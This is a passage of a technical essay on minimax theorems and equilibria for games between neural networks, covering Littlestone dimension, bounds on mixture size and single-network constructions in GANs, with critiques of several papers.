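Games that end in a win or a loss can have a value without compact strategy sets or continuous payoffs. Hanneke and colleagues replace both conditions with a limit on the complexity of the table of outcomes, measured by its Littlestone dimension.

Each strategy of one player defines a function that gives the outcome, 0 or 1, against every strategy of the opponent. To identify an unknown strategy, someone can ask for its outcome against one opposing strategy at a time, choosing each question based on the earlier answers. The Littlestone dimension is the largest d for which d such questions can be planned so that each of the 2^d possible sequences of answers fits at least one strategy.

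In the larger-number game with the numbers 1 to 8, the questions can halve the remaining range three times, so the dimension is 3. With the numbers 1 to N it is log₂ N, rounded down, and with all natural numbers it is infinite. In "Guess My Number", Bob wins only if he picks the same number as Alice. Once an answer shows that Bob's pick beats 7, his number must be 7, which settles the answers to all other questions. The dimension is therefore 1, even though both players have infinitely many strategies.

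Hanneke and colleagues prove that a 0/1 game with finite Littlestone dimension has no minimax gap between mixtures, even if each player may mix only finitely many strategies. The players can therefore get as close to an equilibrium as they like, but an exact one may not exist. In "Guess My Number", Alice can pick evenly among the first N numbers, so that Bob wins with probability at most 1/N. A larger N lowers that bound, but no distribution brings Bob's best chance of winning down to 0, because every distribution gives some number a positive probability.

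The proof shows that if the game had a gap, its table would contain the larger-number game. Suppose the v-player can guarantee only α by committing first but can get at least β > α by replying. The players take turns adding mixtures, each of which does well against every pure strategy the opponent has used so far. The payoff between one player's mixture and the other's is at least β if the v-player added theirs later and at most α if they added it earlier. The mixtures therefore form an approximate copy of the larger-number game. MIT's *6.S890* (2023), a course on multi-agent learning, sketches how to make the copy exact. Drawing a limited number of pure strategies from each mixture preserves the pattern, and Ramsey's theorem, which finds regular patterns in any large enough structure, then yields long exact copies among the pure strategies. A game with finite Littlestone dimension can't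 contain arbitrarily long copies, so it can't have a gap.

Holzman proved that a 0/1 game and all its subgames have a value exactly when the infinite larger-number game doesn't appear among them. Payoffs between networks are usually real numbers. For that case, the MIT course describes an extension by Daskalakis and Golowich, which shows that an approximate equilibrium exists if no subgame comes close to a rescaled larger-number game.

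The Littlestone dimension can be infinite even when the number of weights is fixed. For example, suppose a unit has a single weight a and outputs 1 when its input is at most a and 0 otherwise. Successive inputs can keep halving the interval that contains a forever, so the dimension is infinite. Finite precision makes the dimension finite, because it is at most the base-2 logarithm of the number of strategies. A network with 1,000 weights of 32 bits has dimension at most 32,000.

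That bound does not help find the equilibrium. The MIT course cites a result of Hazan and Koren about algorithms that can only query best replies and payoffs. For every d, there is a 0/1 game of Littlestone dimension d in which such an algorithm needs about 2^(d/2) queries to find a 1/4-equilibrium.

### Do the theorems cover the networks that researchers train?

Two papers from 2026 apply Glicksberg's theorem to neural players. *DUEL* (Qiu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) trains a vision-language model, which takes images as well as text, without human labels. Two players, a Challenger and a Solver, start from the same model. The Challenger writes a true claim about an image and then a false claim that differs from it as little as possible, and the Solver judges both. The Challenger's reward is the negative of the Solver's, plus a bonus for keeping the two claims similar.

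The bonus means that the rewards don't sum to zero, but subtracting it from the Solver's reward makes the game zero-sum without changing the equilibria. Oliehoek, van der Pol and colleagues (2017) show in *GANGs*, an earlier version of their GAN paper, that adding a term to a player's payoff doesn't change the equilibria if only the opponent controls that term. This applies to the bonus because only the Challenger controls the similarity of the claims.

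Qiu and colleagues assume that the images come from a finite or compact set, that both players' weights lie in compact sets, and that the payoff is continuous in the weights. They correctly conclude that a mixed equilibrium exists. But in their proof they also claim that the Solver's best result is the same whichever player commits first to a single weight setting. This doesn't follow from their assumptions. The circle game meets all three, yet its payoff changes from about −2/3 to 1/3 when the order of commitment changes.

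The paper also describes mixed strategies as distributions over outputs, while Glicksberg's theorem concerns distributions over weight settings. A single model that samples its text produces a distribution over outputs, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that one model of the given size can produce the distribution needed for equilibrium.

Qiu and colleagues justify the compactness assumption by pointing to weight decay, which shrinks the weights a little at each step, and gradient clipping, which limits the size of each update. This seems reasonable, because in plain gradient descent the two together keep the weights within a fixed distance of zero. Finite precision would also keep them bounded.

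The larger problem is that DUEL doesn't train mixtures. Its algorithm updates one Challenger and one Solver against each other and returns the final pair, without keeping a pool of earlier versions to draw from. The equilibrium the theorem guarantees may need several networks on each side, so the theorem doesn't support the paper's claim that the game is "a stable adversarial learning framework". Training can be unstable even when a pure equilibrium exists, as in the three-point version of the circle game. The improvements DUEL reports on visual reasoning tests don't depend on the theorem.

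The paper also concludes that at equilibrium the Solver is equally accurate on true and false claims. This assumes the equilibrium is a single pair of networks, which the theorem doesn't guarantee. The paper argues that if the Solver were more accurate on true claims, the Challenger would gain by making those harder. But the Challenger would gain from this even if the two accuracies were equal, so the argument doesn't show that they must be equal.

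*Parametric Open Source Games* states the existence result more carefully, using Glicksberg's theorem only for a mixed equilibrium and adding the quasi-concavity condition for a pure one. In its games, each player's behaviour depends on both players' weights, as if each could read the other's code. Mixing still makes sense here because each player draws its weights before the other's become visible.

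The paper tests directly for equilibrium in single weight settings. Two players with one weight each, between −5 and 5, play the Prisoner's Dilemma. Each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. A player with weight x facing an opponent with weight y cooperates with probability σ(x + γy), where σ rises smoothly from 0 to 1 and γ sets how strongly each player responds to the other's weight.

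With γ = 0.7, if both players start with equal weights near 0 and take small steps that raise their own payoffs, both weights climb to 5, where the players almost always cooperate and earn about 3 each. This pair is not an equilibrium, because a player who jumps to about −4.5 while the other stays at 5 raises their payoff to nearly 4. That player then cooperates only about a quarter of the time, while the other still cooperates more than 85% of the time. Players taking small steps never find this jump, because lowering the weight slightly from 5 reduces the payoff. With γ = 1.5, the same pair is a pure equilibrium.

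The check covered 1,000 values across each player's whole range, which was possible because each player has only one weight. With even ten weights per player, a grid that fine would need 10³⁰ points.

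## How many networks must the mixture contain?

The equilibrium mixture that Glicksberg's theorem guarantees may spread its probability over infinitely many weight settings, in which case nobody could store or train it. If a player tolerates a small error, finitely many networks are enough, and a random sampling argument gives an upper bound on the number.

### Sampling from the ideal mixture

Let P\* be the generator's ideal mixture and V the value of the game, so that F(P\*, v) ≤ V for every discriminator v. Assume for now that payoffs lie between 0 and 1. Draw T networks at random from P\*, and form a smaller mixture by assigning probability 1/T to each draw, so that a network drawn twice has probability 2/T.

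Against one fixed discriminator, the T payoffs are independent random numbers whose mean is at most V. Their average behaves like the result of an opinion poll, which gets closer to the true figure as the sample grows. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability, limits how often the poll can be badly wrong:

probability that the average exceeds V + ε ≤ e^(−2Tε²)

With ε = 0.1, this limit is about 14% for 100 networks and 0.005% for 500.

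The small mixture has to hold up against every discriminator at once. If there are n of them, the chance that at least one beats V + ε is at most the sum of the separate chances, n · e^(−2Tε²). When this sum is below 1, some draw of T networks must leave no such discriminator, so a good small mixture exists. The condition is

T > ln n / (2ε²)

Lipton and Young published this result in 1994 in *Simple Strategies for Large Zero-Sum Games with Applications to Complexity Theory*, and noted that Althöfer had found it independently. The same argument gives a small mixture for the discriminator, where n is now the number of generators. Together the two small mixtures form an ε-equilibrium.

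The number of networks one player needs grows logarithmically with the number of strategies the opponent has. At ε = 0.1, doubling the opponent's strategies adds about 35 networks. Each extra bit of storage doubles the number of possible weight settings, so each 8-bit weight in the opposing network adds about 277 networks.

| Weights in the opposing network (8 bits each) | Networks that suffice, ε = 0.1 | Networks that suffice, ε = 0.01 |
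|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 280,000 | 28 million |
| 1 million | 280 million | 28 billion |
| 1 trillion | 2.8 × 10¹⁴ | 2.8 × 10¹⁶ |

These figures also hold for a mixture of generators under the simple GAN payoff, although that payoff runs from −1 to 1. When the discriminator is fixed, the generator affects only the average score of the generated images, which stays between 0 and 1. A mixture of discriminators would need four times as many networks, because the average scores of the real and generated images both depend on the discriminator.

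A grid over the weights, like the one in the proof of Glicksberg's theorem, needs exponentially many points in the number of weights, so linear growth is a large improvement. It is still far too many networks to train. The argument also doesn't show how to find them. At ε = 0.1, adding another 230 networks makes at least 99% of draws work, but the draws must come from P\*, which nobody has.

### Continuous weights

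If weights can take any value in a range, the opponent has infinitely many strategies and the formula gives no finite answer. Arora and colleagues prove a version that covers this case. They write the payoff in a general form,

F(u, v) = average of φ(D_v(x)) over real data + average of φ(1 − D_v(G_u(h))) over random noise

where φ is a concave function. The original GAN has φ(x) = log x. The choice φ(x) = x gives the simple payoff plus 1, which is the same game. Their theorem states that there are T generators which, played with equal probability, form an ε-equilibrium with a single discriminator, where

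T = C · Δ² · p · log(L · L′ · L_φ · p / ε) / ε²

The symbols have these meanings:

- p is the number of weights in a network.
- Δ is the largest size φ can reach, so φ stays between −Δ and Δ.
- L limits how fast a network's output changes when its weights change.
- L′ limits how fast the output changes when the input changes.
- L_φ limits how fast φ changes.
- C is a constant that is the same for every game. The theorem does not give its value.

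The new step in the proof handles the infinite set of discriminators. It uses a net, a finite set of weight settings chosen so that every possible setting is very close to one of them. Replacing a setting with the nearest one in the net changes the payoff by at most ε/2. The sampling argument then applies to the net with an error of at most ε/2, so the total error is at most ε for any discriminator.

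The net is enormous, but only the logarithm of its size matters, and that is roughly p times the logarithm in the formula. The logarithm in the formula replaces the number of bits per weight used before. L and L′ can grow exponentially with the number of layers in a network, but they appear only inside this logarithm. Even if L · L′ · L_φ were 10²⁰, each weight would contribute about 51 to the logarithm of the net's size at ε = 0.1, compared with 5.5 for an 8-bit weight.

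Δ matters more because the formula squares it. With the modified logarithm log(δ + (1 − δ)x) and δ = 0.01, Δ is about 4.6, and the mixture is about 21 times as large as for Δ = 1.

### Why one discriminator is enough

In the theorem, only the generators are mixed. The discriminator plays a single strategy, outputting 1/2 for every image.

A discriminator that always answers 1/2 gets a payoff of 2φ(1/2) whatever the generator does, so the value of the game is at least 2φ(1/2). The generator can hold the payoff down to the same number if some mixture reproduces the real data almost exactly. When real and generated images have the same distribution, the discriminator's payoff is the average of φ(D(x)) + φ(1 − D(x)), which is never more than 2φ(1/2) because φ is concave. If such a mixture exists, the value is therefore exactly 2φ(1/2), and always answering 1/2 is optimal.

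The second observation assumes that for any image, some generator in the class produces almost exactly that image every time. An ordinary network can easily do this by multiplying the noise by zero and storing the image in the constants of its last layer. The ideal mixture then replays real images by picking one at random and using the generator that produces it. A discriminator can hardly distinguish the result from the data, since its scores change only slightly between nearly identical images.

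The assumption holds in Farnia and Ozdaglar's one-dimensional game where the data are wider than the output of any single generator. A generator with spread s = 0 puts all its output at its mean m, so a mixture of such generators whose means follow the data distribution matches the data exactly. That game has no pure equilibrium, but it has a mixed one with value 0. The assumption fails in their reversed example, where every generator's output is wider than the data. Mixing can't narrow the output, so the discriminator keeps its advantage.

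The class of discriminators must also contain one that answers 1/2 everywhere, which rules out the circle game.

The number of generators in the formula doesn't depend on the data. It is the same whether the real images fall into three types or three million, because the mixture has to work only against discriminators with p weights, which can't detect every difference between generated and real images.

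### How far the bounds are from the truth

Both formulas give a sufficient number of networks, but a game may need far fewer. In the circle game, the discriminator has one weight. If that weight takes 8 bits, the sampling formula gives 278 generators at ε = 0.1, but three generators reach the equilibrium exactly. Random draws rarely give the three angles equal shares, so it takes many draws to even them out, whereas someone who knows the equilibrium can pick the three generators directly.

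Other games need a number of generators that grows in proportion to the discriminator's capacity. Suppose the real data are N equally likely images, each generator can produce only one image, and the discriminator can memorise, giving a score of 1 to any set of the real images and 0 to everything else. A mixture of T generators covers at most T of the images. The discriminator can give a 1 to all the others, so the payoff is at least 1 − T/N. The value of the game is 0, so a mixture needs at least 0.9N generators to bring the payoff within 0.1 of it. The discriminator has 2^N strategies, so the sampling formula gives about 35N generators, which grows at the right rate but is about 40 times too large.

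Klein and Young, in *On the Number of Iterations for Dantzig-Wolfe Optimization and Packing-Covering Approximation Algorithms*, prove a general lower bound using payoff tables filled at random with zeros and ones. If the opponent has m strategies and each entry is 1 with probability q, then in a large table almost certainly every near-optimal mixture contains at least a constant times log(m)/(qε²) strategies. Here the error ε is a fraction of the game's value instead of a fixed amount.

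A few strategies can't protect a player against very many replies. For any small set of columns in the table, some of the huge number of rows will by luck have unusually many ones in those columns, and the opponent can choose to play only those rows. The number of columns has to grow with log m before such rows become too rare to exploit.

When q is a fixed number such as 1/4, this lower bound grows with log m and 1/ε² in the same way as Lipton and Young's upper bound, so nobody can improve the sampling formula for all games by more than a constant factor. That factor could be large, because the constants in the two proofs differ by a factor of more than 2,000. Random tables are also a poor model of games between networks, because two networks with similar weights usually earn similar payoffs, while neighbouring strategies in a random table have unrelated payoffs. Klein and Young's result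 therefore doesn't show that GANs need large mixtures.

### Mixtures that researchers have trained

Arora and colleagues tested the idea in 2017 with a method called MIX+GAN. It trains several generators and several discriminators with the same architecture but separate weights. Each network also has a probability of being played, which training adjusts along with its weights. The payoff is the average over all generator-discriminator pairs, weighted by their probabilities. GPU memory limited them to about five networks on each side. Some networks tended to collapse and lose nearly all their probability, so the method adds a penalty for probabilities that are far from equal.

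They measured the results on CIFAR-10 with the Inception score. Real images score 11.24.

| Players | Type of GAN | Inception score |
|---|---|---|
| One generator, one discriminator | DCGAN (a standard convolutional design) | 7.16 |
| One pair with five times as many weights | DCGAN | 7.34 |
| Five generators, five discriminators | DCGAN | 7.72 |
| One generator, one discriminator | Wasserstein GAN | 3.82 |
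| Five generators, five discriminators | Wasserstein GAN | 4.04 |

The comparison with the larger pair is the most informative. The mixture and the larger pair have about the same total number of weights, and the larger pair was tried with 27 sets of training settings, so extra weights alone don't explain the gain. The result is still modest, since several single pairs with other designs scored higher at the time, up to 8.59, and mixing the parts of one of those designs made its score worse.

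The experiment gives little evidence about equilibria. It used five networks, far fewer than the number in the theorem, and nobody checked how much either side could gain by changing its strategy. The mixture could have helped for other reasons, such as giving each generator more varied feedback.

In *MGAN*, Hoang, Nguyen and colleagues (2017) criticised MIX+GAN for needing so much computation and for having nothing that encourages its generators to differ. Their method uses one discriminator and ten generators that share all their weights except those in the first layer. An extra network, the classifier, predicts which generator made each image. Training rewards the generators when the classifier is correct, which encourages them to make different images.

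The bonus was essential in a test with eight separate clusters of points. Four generators trained without it all produced points around the same cluster. With a moderate bonus they covered all eight, and with too large a bonus their points shrank to four tight clusters. A mixture that could cover the data may fail to if every generator learns the same thing.

On CIFAR-10, MGAN scored 8.33 without the labels that the DCGAN versions in the table used. Some generators specialised in ships, some in horses, and some in birds and aeroplanes, while one of the ten collapsed late in training. On ImageNet, a much more varied set of photographs, 32 generators did not do considerably better than ten. Hoang and colleagues also prove that the equilibrium reproduces the data, but their proof assumes networks with enough capacity, so it doesn't address networks of fixed size.

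Other researchers add generators one after another. AdaGAN, for instance, gives more weight in each round to the real images that earlier generators missed. Hoang and colleagues object that this requires a single generator to do well on at least some kinds of image, which GANs of that time could not do on ImageNet.

*DO-GAN* (Aung, Wang and colleagues, 2021) points out that neither MIX+GAN nor MGAN is guaranteed to reach a mixed equilibrium. It uses the double oracle algorithm, which works much like the growing pool of Oliehoek and colleagues. To save memory, one version discards the networks with the lowest probability when the pool gets too big. With a GAN built from a stack of generators, this version lowered the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), a measure of how far generated images are from real ones, from 6.98 to 6.32.

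The double oracle algorithm reaches an equilibrium in finite zero-sum games if each new strategy is a true best reply. DO-GAN only approximates best replies by training, so the guarantee doesn't fully carry over. Aung and colleagues suggest, but don't prove, that an equilibrium may need only a few networks, which would explain why small pools help. *Double Oracle Neural Architecture Search for Game Theoretic Deep Learning Models* (2024) extends the method to search for the networks' architectures as well as their weights.

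### Better training for a single pair

Mixtures never became the standard way to train GANs. Much of the later progress came from changing the payoff and the architecture while keeping one generator and one discriminator. *The GAN is dead; long live the GAN!* (Huang, Gokaslan and colleagues, 2025) gives a recent example, R3GAN. Its discriminator scores each generated image relative to a real one, which makes it harder for the generator to win by producing only a few kinds of image. Two penalties keep the discriminator's scores from changing too steeply, one around real images and one around generated images.

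They tested these choices on a set of images with 1,000 equally common types. With both penalties, the generator produced 693 of the types under the standard GAN payoff and all 1,000 under the relative payoff. With only the penalty on real images, training broke down under either payoff.

The last result is a reason for caution about the paper's own theorem. Huang and colleagues prove that training converges with either penalty alone, provided it starts close enough to an equilibrium at which the generator reproduces the data. Early in training, the networks are far from such an equilibrium. The theorem also assumes that the generator can match the data, the case in which the existence of a pure equilibrium was least in doubt.

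R3GAN reached an FID of 1.96 on CIFAR-10 with about 40 million weights across its two networks. The version for face photographs has a discriminator with 23 million weights. For a discriminator of that size, with 8-bit weights and payoffs between 0 and 1, the sampling formula gives an upper bound of 6.4 billion generators at ε = 0.1. R3GAN uses one, which is consistent with that bound. Its success shows that one generator can cover a great deal of variety, but not that the final pair is an equilibrium. An image generator can cover this variety because it turns each new list of random numbers into a different image, whereas each generator on the circle could produce only a single point.

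Researchers still disagree about how far the problem of missing variety has been solved. *One Pass Is Not Enough* (2026), which proposes another kind of image generator, still calls mode collapse "the central concern with adversarial training". Mode collapse occurs when a generator produces only some of the kinds of image in the data. The paper bases this judgement on earlier studies, not on a new test of R3GAN. Huang and colleagues measured how much of the variety in the real images their generator covers. They found its coverage similar to or slightly below that of diffusion models, the main rival method, and above that of earlier GANs. They haven't yet tested R3GAN on high-resolution ImageNet or text-to-image generation.

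## Can one larger network replace the mixture?

A generator turns random numbers into images, so a large enough one can use some of its random input to choose between smaller generators inside it. Its images have almost the same distribution as those from a mixture of the smaller generators, even though its weights are fixed. Arora and colleagues use this idea to turn their mixed equilibrium into a pure one, and Gidel and colleagues extend it to a wider range of games.

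### A generator with a built-in selector

Arora and colleagues start with the T generators of their mixture, each with p weights, and combine them into one network with one extra layer:

1. Besides its usual noise h, the network receives one more random number, h₀, drawn from a standard normal distribution. Cuts z₁, z₂, … divide the number line into T intervals, and h₀ is equally likely to land in each.
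2. A small two-layer network turns h₀ into T switches. For each cut it computes f_i = max(0, (h₀ − z_i + δ/2)/δ) − max(0, (h₀ − z_i − δ/2)/δ), which is 0 below the cut and 1 above it, with a ramp of width δ in between. Switch i is f_{i−1} − f_i, with f₀ = 1 and f_T = 0. It equals 1 when h₀ is in interval i and 0 when h₀ is in any other.
3. All T generators process h. Each gate in a generator's last layer would normally output max(0, s). It now outputs max(0, s − M(1 − x_i)), where x_i is the generator's switch and M is larger than any possible output. If x_i = 1 nothing changes, and if x_i = 0 the gate outputs 0.
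4. The final layer adds up the T outputs. Only one of them can be different from 0, so the sum is that generator's image.

This fails only when h₀ lands on a ramp, where two switches are partly on and the output is meaningless. Narrower ramps make this as rare as desired. Arora and colleagues make it rare enough to change the payoff by at most ε/2, and they choose a mixture whose error is also at most ε/2.

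In the circle game, each of the three generators produces a single angle. The cuts are at −0.43 and 0.43, and the combined network outputs 120·x₂ + 240·x₃ degrees. With ramps 0.01 wide, h₀ lands on a ramp about 0.7% of the time. No discriminator with a single bump can earn more than 0.004 against this network, but one can earn about 1/3 or more against any single fixed angle.

The combined network has about T·p weights, because the selector adds only a few for each generator and each output gate. T grows in proportion to p/ε², so the total grows as p²/ε², up to logarithms. Making the discriminator ten times larger therefore makes the combined generator about a hundred times larger. For a discriminator with a million 8-bit weights, the sampling formula gave 280 million generators at ε = 0.1. If each also has a million weights, the combined network has 2.8 × 10¹⁴ weights.

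Sharing weights between the generators would reduce their total size. The ten generators in Hoang and colleagues' MGAN share every layer after the first, so together they amount to one network with a selector at its input. But the shared layers limit how much the generators can differ, while the theorem requires generators that can differ in any way.

Arora and colleagues also point out that GANs normally use highly structured networks, such as convolutional ones, and the selector doesn't fit that structure. They leave open whether the original architectures have pure equilibria.

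### Which opponents the proof covers

The proof in the paper's appendix bounds the payoff only against the original discriminators, which have p weights, although the theorem can be read as allowing both players to grow to about p²/ε² weights. The equilibrium discriminator always outputs 1/2, so no generator, whatever its size, can change the payoff. The result is therefore a pure ε-equilibrium of a game in which the generator is much larger than any discriminator it faces.

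However large the discriminators are, the argument requires a larger generator. Against discriminators with q weights, the mixture needs about q/ε² generators of p weights each, so the combined network has about pq/ε² weights. If the discriminators are then allowed that many weights, the generator must grow by another factor of about p/ε².

A larger discriminator can also beat the network that the proof constructs. The ideal mixture may consist of generators that each reproduce one stored image, in which case the combined network can output at most T different images. With T = 280 million and images the size of those in CIFAR-10, storing them all takes about 9 × 10¹¹ numbers, less than 1% of the combined network's weights. A discriminator large enough to store them can score those images 0 and everything else 1. If the real data are much more varied than the stored images, its payoff is close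 to 1, the maximum.

This doesn't prove that equally large players have no equilibrium. A generator of the same size might use its weights to vary its images instead of storing them, and come close enough to the data that no discriminator of that size could tell its images from the data.

The theorem doesn't cover the circle game, where no discriminator outputs 1/2 everywhere. The three-angle generator keeps the payoff almost at 0 when it commits first, but the payoff is still about −2/3 when the discriminator commits first. Enlarging the generator therefore reduces the minimax gap only from about 1 to about 2/3, because the discriminator also has to mix its strategies.

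### Blending what the networks do

Gidel and colleagues assume that the payoff depends only on the models (functions or distributions) that both players' weights represent, and that it is concave in the maximizing player's model and convex in the minimizing player's.

The models that networks of a fixed size can represent don't form a convex set, so Gidel and colleagues add all the missing blends to get the convex hull, the smallest convex set that contains every model in the class. If the original sets are compact, the game played on the hulls satisfies the conditions of Sion's theorem and has an equilibrium. This is a smaller extension than the infinite-capacity game in Goodfellow's first analysis, which allows any function or distribution, because the hull contains only blends of networks of the given size.

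A blend of generators is a mixture of networks, while a blend of discriminators is a single function that averages their scores. This averaging differs from drawing a discriminator at random. Suppose one discriminator scores a real image 0.9 and another scores it 0.1. With the original GAN's logarithms, drawing one of the two at random gives an average payoff of −1.20 for that image, while averaging the scores to 0.5 gives −0.69. Averaging is never worse for the discriminator because the payoff is concave.

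When the payoff is bilinear, meaning linear in each model separately, a finite blend is enough, by a sampling argument like the earlier one. The number of networks needed is proportional to the number of weights in the opponent's network. Two other results show that a single wider network can represent such a blend.

**Averages of functions.** A network with Kn weights can compute the exact average of K networks with n weights each. It contains the K networks side by side, with no connections between them, and its last layer adds their outputs and divides by K. This works for any kind of network unit. In the circle game, a discriminator that averages three bumps, one at each real angle, guarantees a payoff of at least 0 against every generator. Together with the three-angle generator, it closes the gap left above.

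Gidel and colleagues prove that a network with K(n + 6) weights can produce almost the same distribution as an equal mixture of K generators with n weights each. Their result applies to networks of max(0, ·) units (ReLU networks) whose only random input is one number z between 0 and 1.

One way to build such a network is to cut the range of z into K equal pieces. On piece k, generator k receives K·z − (k − 1), which runs from 0 to 1 as z crosses the piece. The same random number selects a generator and provides its noise. The other generators receive numbers outside the range from 0 to 1, where the theorem assumes that their outputs are constant, so the network can subtract those constants with a few extra units. The subtraction is wrong only on narrow ramps between the pieces. Steeper ramps reduce the error but require larger weights, and the theorem allows weights up to K times as large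 as those of the small generators.

### The limited-capacity theorem

Putting these results together gives the main theorem. Suppose a player wants to be safe against opponents with n weights. It needs a blend of about n/ε² networks, each with n weights, so one network that holds the blend has about n²/ε² weights. If both players have p weights, the argument can be run backwards to find the largest opponents they are safe against:

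n ≈ C · ε · √(p / log(R√p/ε))

Here R is the largest size that any weight of the two large networks may have. In the proof, C is 1/(2D), where D is the most that a player can change the payoff by switching networks. The theorem guarantees a pair (u\*, v\*), each with p weights, such that

max over small v of F(u\*, v) ≤ min over small u of F(u, v\*) + ε + 2L̃/R

where "small" means having at most n weights. L̃ measures how fast the payoff changes when a player's model changes. Apart from the extra term 2L̃/R, such a pair is a limited-capacity equilibrium.

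For two networks with a trillion weights each, ε = 0.1 and R = 1, the logarithm is about 16. Leaving out C, the formula then makes them safe against opponents with up to roughly 25,000 weights. Including C with D = 1 halves this to about 12,500. For networks with 23 million weights, like the R3GAN discriminator for face photographs, the limit is about 150 weights before the constant. Being safe against opponents with a million weights takes networks with about 2 × 10¹⁵ weights.

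Even these figures overstate what the theorem guarantees, because two other terms in it matter at R = 1. In the simple GAN payoff, moving a fraction of a generator's probability changes the payoff by at most that fraction, so L̃ is 1 and the extra term 2L̃/R is 2. The payoff only ranges from −1 to 1, so the inequality would hold for any pair of networks. The theorem also limits the opponents' weights, and the limit it guarantees is only R·n/p, which is 0.000000025 in the trillion-weight example. A network with all its weights that small outputs nearly the same thing whatever its input.

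Increasing R fixes both problems and requires few extra weights, because R otherwise appears only inside the logarithm. If the large networks may have weights as large as about 58 million, their opponents can have about 17,000 weights of size up to 1, and the extra term is negligible. But trained networks don't normally have weights that large, so the theorem offers little reassurance about the networks engineers use.

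The size of the larger network depends on how we count its weights. Putting K copies side by side takes Kn weights if the networks have one hidden layer. A deeper, fully connected network also has weights connecting the copies. These are all zero here, but they are still part of the architecture, so the total can approach K²n. With this count, the same argument covers opponents with fewer than 100 weights in the trillion-weight example.

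### Which games the theorem covers

Gidel and colleagues' main theorem requires a bilinear payoff. The simple GAN payoff is bilinear, and so is any payoff that averages the result over independent draws from two distributions. The original GAN payoff isn't bilinear because it contains logarithms, so the main theorem doesn't cover that game, though their result about convex hulls does.

Each player that produces a distribution must be a ReLU network with one random number as input, and the smaller networks inside it must output values between 0 and 1. A player that computes a function, such as a discriminator, can use any kind of unit. Gidel and colleagues think that the restriction to ReLU units comes only from their method of proof. They think that extending the result to several random inputs is possible but very challenging, and leave the question open. Arora and colleagues avoid the limit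 to one random input by giving the selector its own random number, so the generators' noise can have any number of dimensions.

| | Arora and colleagues | Gidel and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Games | GANs, including the original one with bounded logarithms | Games with a bilinear payoff, including the Wasserstein GAN and Colonel Blotto |
| Players at equilibrium | A generator with about p²/ε² weights and a discriminator that always answers 1/2 | Two networks with p weights each |
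| Opponents covered | Discriminators with p weights, generators of any size | Networks with about ε√p weights on both sides |
| Main extra assumption | Some generator can produce almost any single image | One-dimensional random input |

In both theorems, a network needs about n²/ε² weights, up to logarithmic factors, to be safe against opponents with n weights. The theorems differ in which deviations they allow. In Arora and colleagues' game, the pair is an approximate equilibrium in the ordinary sense, once the discriminators are restricted to p weights. In Gidel and colleagues' theorem, a player may have a better reply even within its own class of networks, because the guarantee covers only replies from much smaller networks. A limited-capacity equilibrium may therefore not be an equilibrium of the game that the two large networks play.

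Gidel and colleagues defend the weaker notion by comparing it to bounded rationality in economics, the study of agents whose abilities are limited. An infinite-capacity equilibrium would require a generator that reproduces the distribution of real-world images exactly, and they think it is unrealistic to expect limited agents, whether people or computers, to find that equilibrium. This is a good argument against infinite capacity, but it doesn't explain why the opponents should be so much smaller than the players, when the two networks in GAN training are usually similar in size.

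### The Colonel Blotto experiment

Gidel and colleagues tested whether a single pair of networks can get close to equilibrium in a game that needs mixing. In Colonel Blotto, two players divide their troops between battlefields, and the player with more troops on a battlefield wins it. Any fixed division loses to some other one, so a good player must be unpredictable. With three battlefields, for example, an even split loses to an opponent who divides their troops between two of them, and putting everything on one battlefield loses to an opponent who divides their troops between the other two.

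The experiment used three battlefields and a smoothed payoff. A player's score on each battlefield is a sigmoid (a smooth S-shaped curve) of the difference in troops, minus 1/2, and the payoff is the average of the three scores. Each player is a ReLU network with four hidden layers of 16 units and 1,139 weights in total. The network turns 16 random numbers into a division of the troops, so one network with fixed weights is already a mixed strategy over divisions. The two networks trained against each other by gradient steps.

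To measure how far a network was from equilibrium, Gidel and colleagues drew 5,000 divisions from it and searched for the division that does best against them. At an exact equilibrium, this best response would gain nothing. In the scaled units of the paper's plot, the gain was 1.5 before training, 1.2 after 400 steps and 0.5 after 800. The gain, averaged over 40 random seeds, fell in the same way for both players. The network learned to avoid both the even split and the divisions that put nearly everything on one battlefield.

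The gains are small because, with this payoff, no division of the troops can beat another by more than about 0.005. This limit arises because the smoothed score is nearly linear and the differences in troops always add up to zero. The fall to a third of the starting gain is therefore more informative than the absolute size of the gain.

This test is stricter than the theorem in one respect. It searches for the strongest opponent of any size, not only the strongest small network. Searching over single divisions is enough, because the payoff is an average over the opponent's divisions, so no mixed opponent can do better than the best single division. The search uses gradient steps, which can stop at a division that is only locally best, so the measured gain is a lower bound on the true gain for the sampled divisions.

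The experiment shows that small networks trained as a single pair can get much closer to equilibrium than the theorem can guarantee. It doesn't test the theorem's numbers, because networks with 1,139 weights and 16 random inputs are outside the theorem's assumptions, and at the accuracy that matters in this game the formula would give an opponent size of less than one weight.

### Does this explain why single pairs train well?

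Gidel and colleagues ask how neural networks regularly find meaningful solutions to games like GANs when equilibria may not exist, and they describe their theorem as a partial answer. Their intuition is that a network is in a sense a blend of smaller networks, because each layer computes weighted sums of the previous layers' outputs. A larger network can contain the larger blends that the classical theorems need.

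This is a good reason to expect that size helps, but it has several gaps as an explanation of what happens in training. The theorem concerns only whether a suitable pair exists. *Exploiting hidden structures in non-convex games for convergence to Nash equilibrium* (2023) notes that the theorem comes with no training algorithm that converges to the pair. Arora and colleagues likewise say of their own result that the existence of an equilibrium doesn't imply that a simple algorithm would find it easily.

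In the CIFAR-10 experiment, the larger single pair scored lower than the whole mixture despite having about as many weights, so having enough weights for a mixture didn't mean that training produced one as good. The comparison isn't exact, because the larger pair had no selector and may not have been able to represent the same mixture.

Network size is a bigger problem. For a pair of networks with 23 million weights, the guarantee covers only opponents of about 150 weights, but the opponent each network faces in training is hundreds of thousands of times larger than that. Farnia and Ozdaglar's runs with frozen discriminators don't contradict the theorem, because the generators that lowered the payoff were full-sized.

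A direct test would be to freeze both networks of a trained pair and train opponents against each from scratch, some much smaller and some full-sized. If the small opponents gained little while a full-sized one gained a lot, the pair would be close to a limited-capacity equilibrium.

*Solving Neural Min-Max Games* offers a rival explanation that includes a training method. It studies two-layer networks in games where the payoff is strongly convex in one network's outputs and strongly concave in the other's, meaning that it curves by at least a fixed amount in every direction. The payoff depends on each network's outputs only at n training examples. Wide enough networks can produce nearly any outputs on those examples, including the blends whose absence causes trouble at fixed size.

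The paper proves that when the two networks take turns making gradient steps from a random start, they reach an ε-equilibrium with high probability, and that the number of steps grows only with log(1/ε). The proof relies on showing that the weights stay close to where they started, so the networks keep their initial flexibility. This full approximate equilibrium holds against opponents of the same size.

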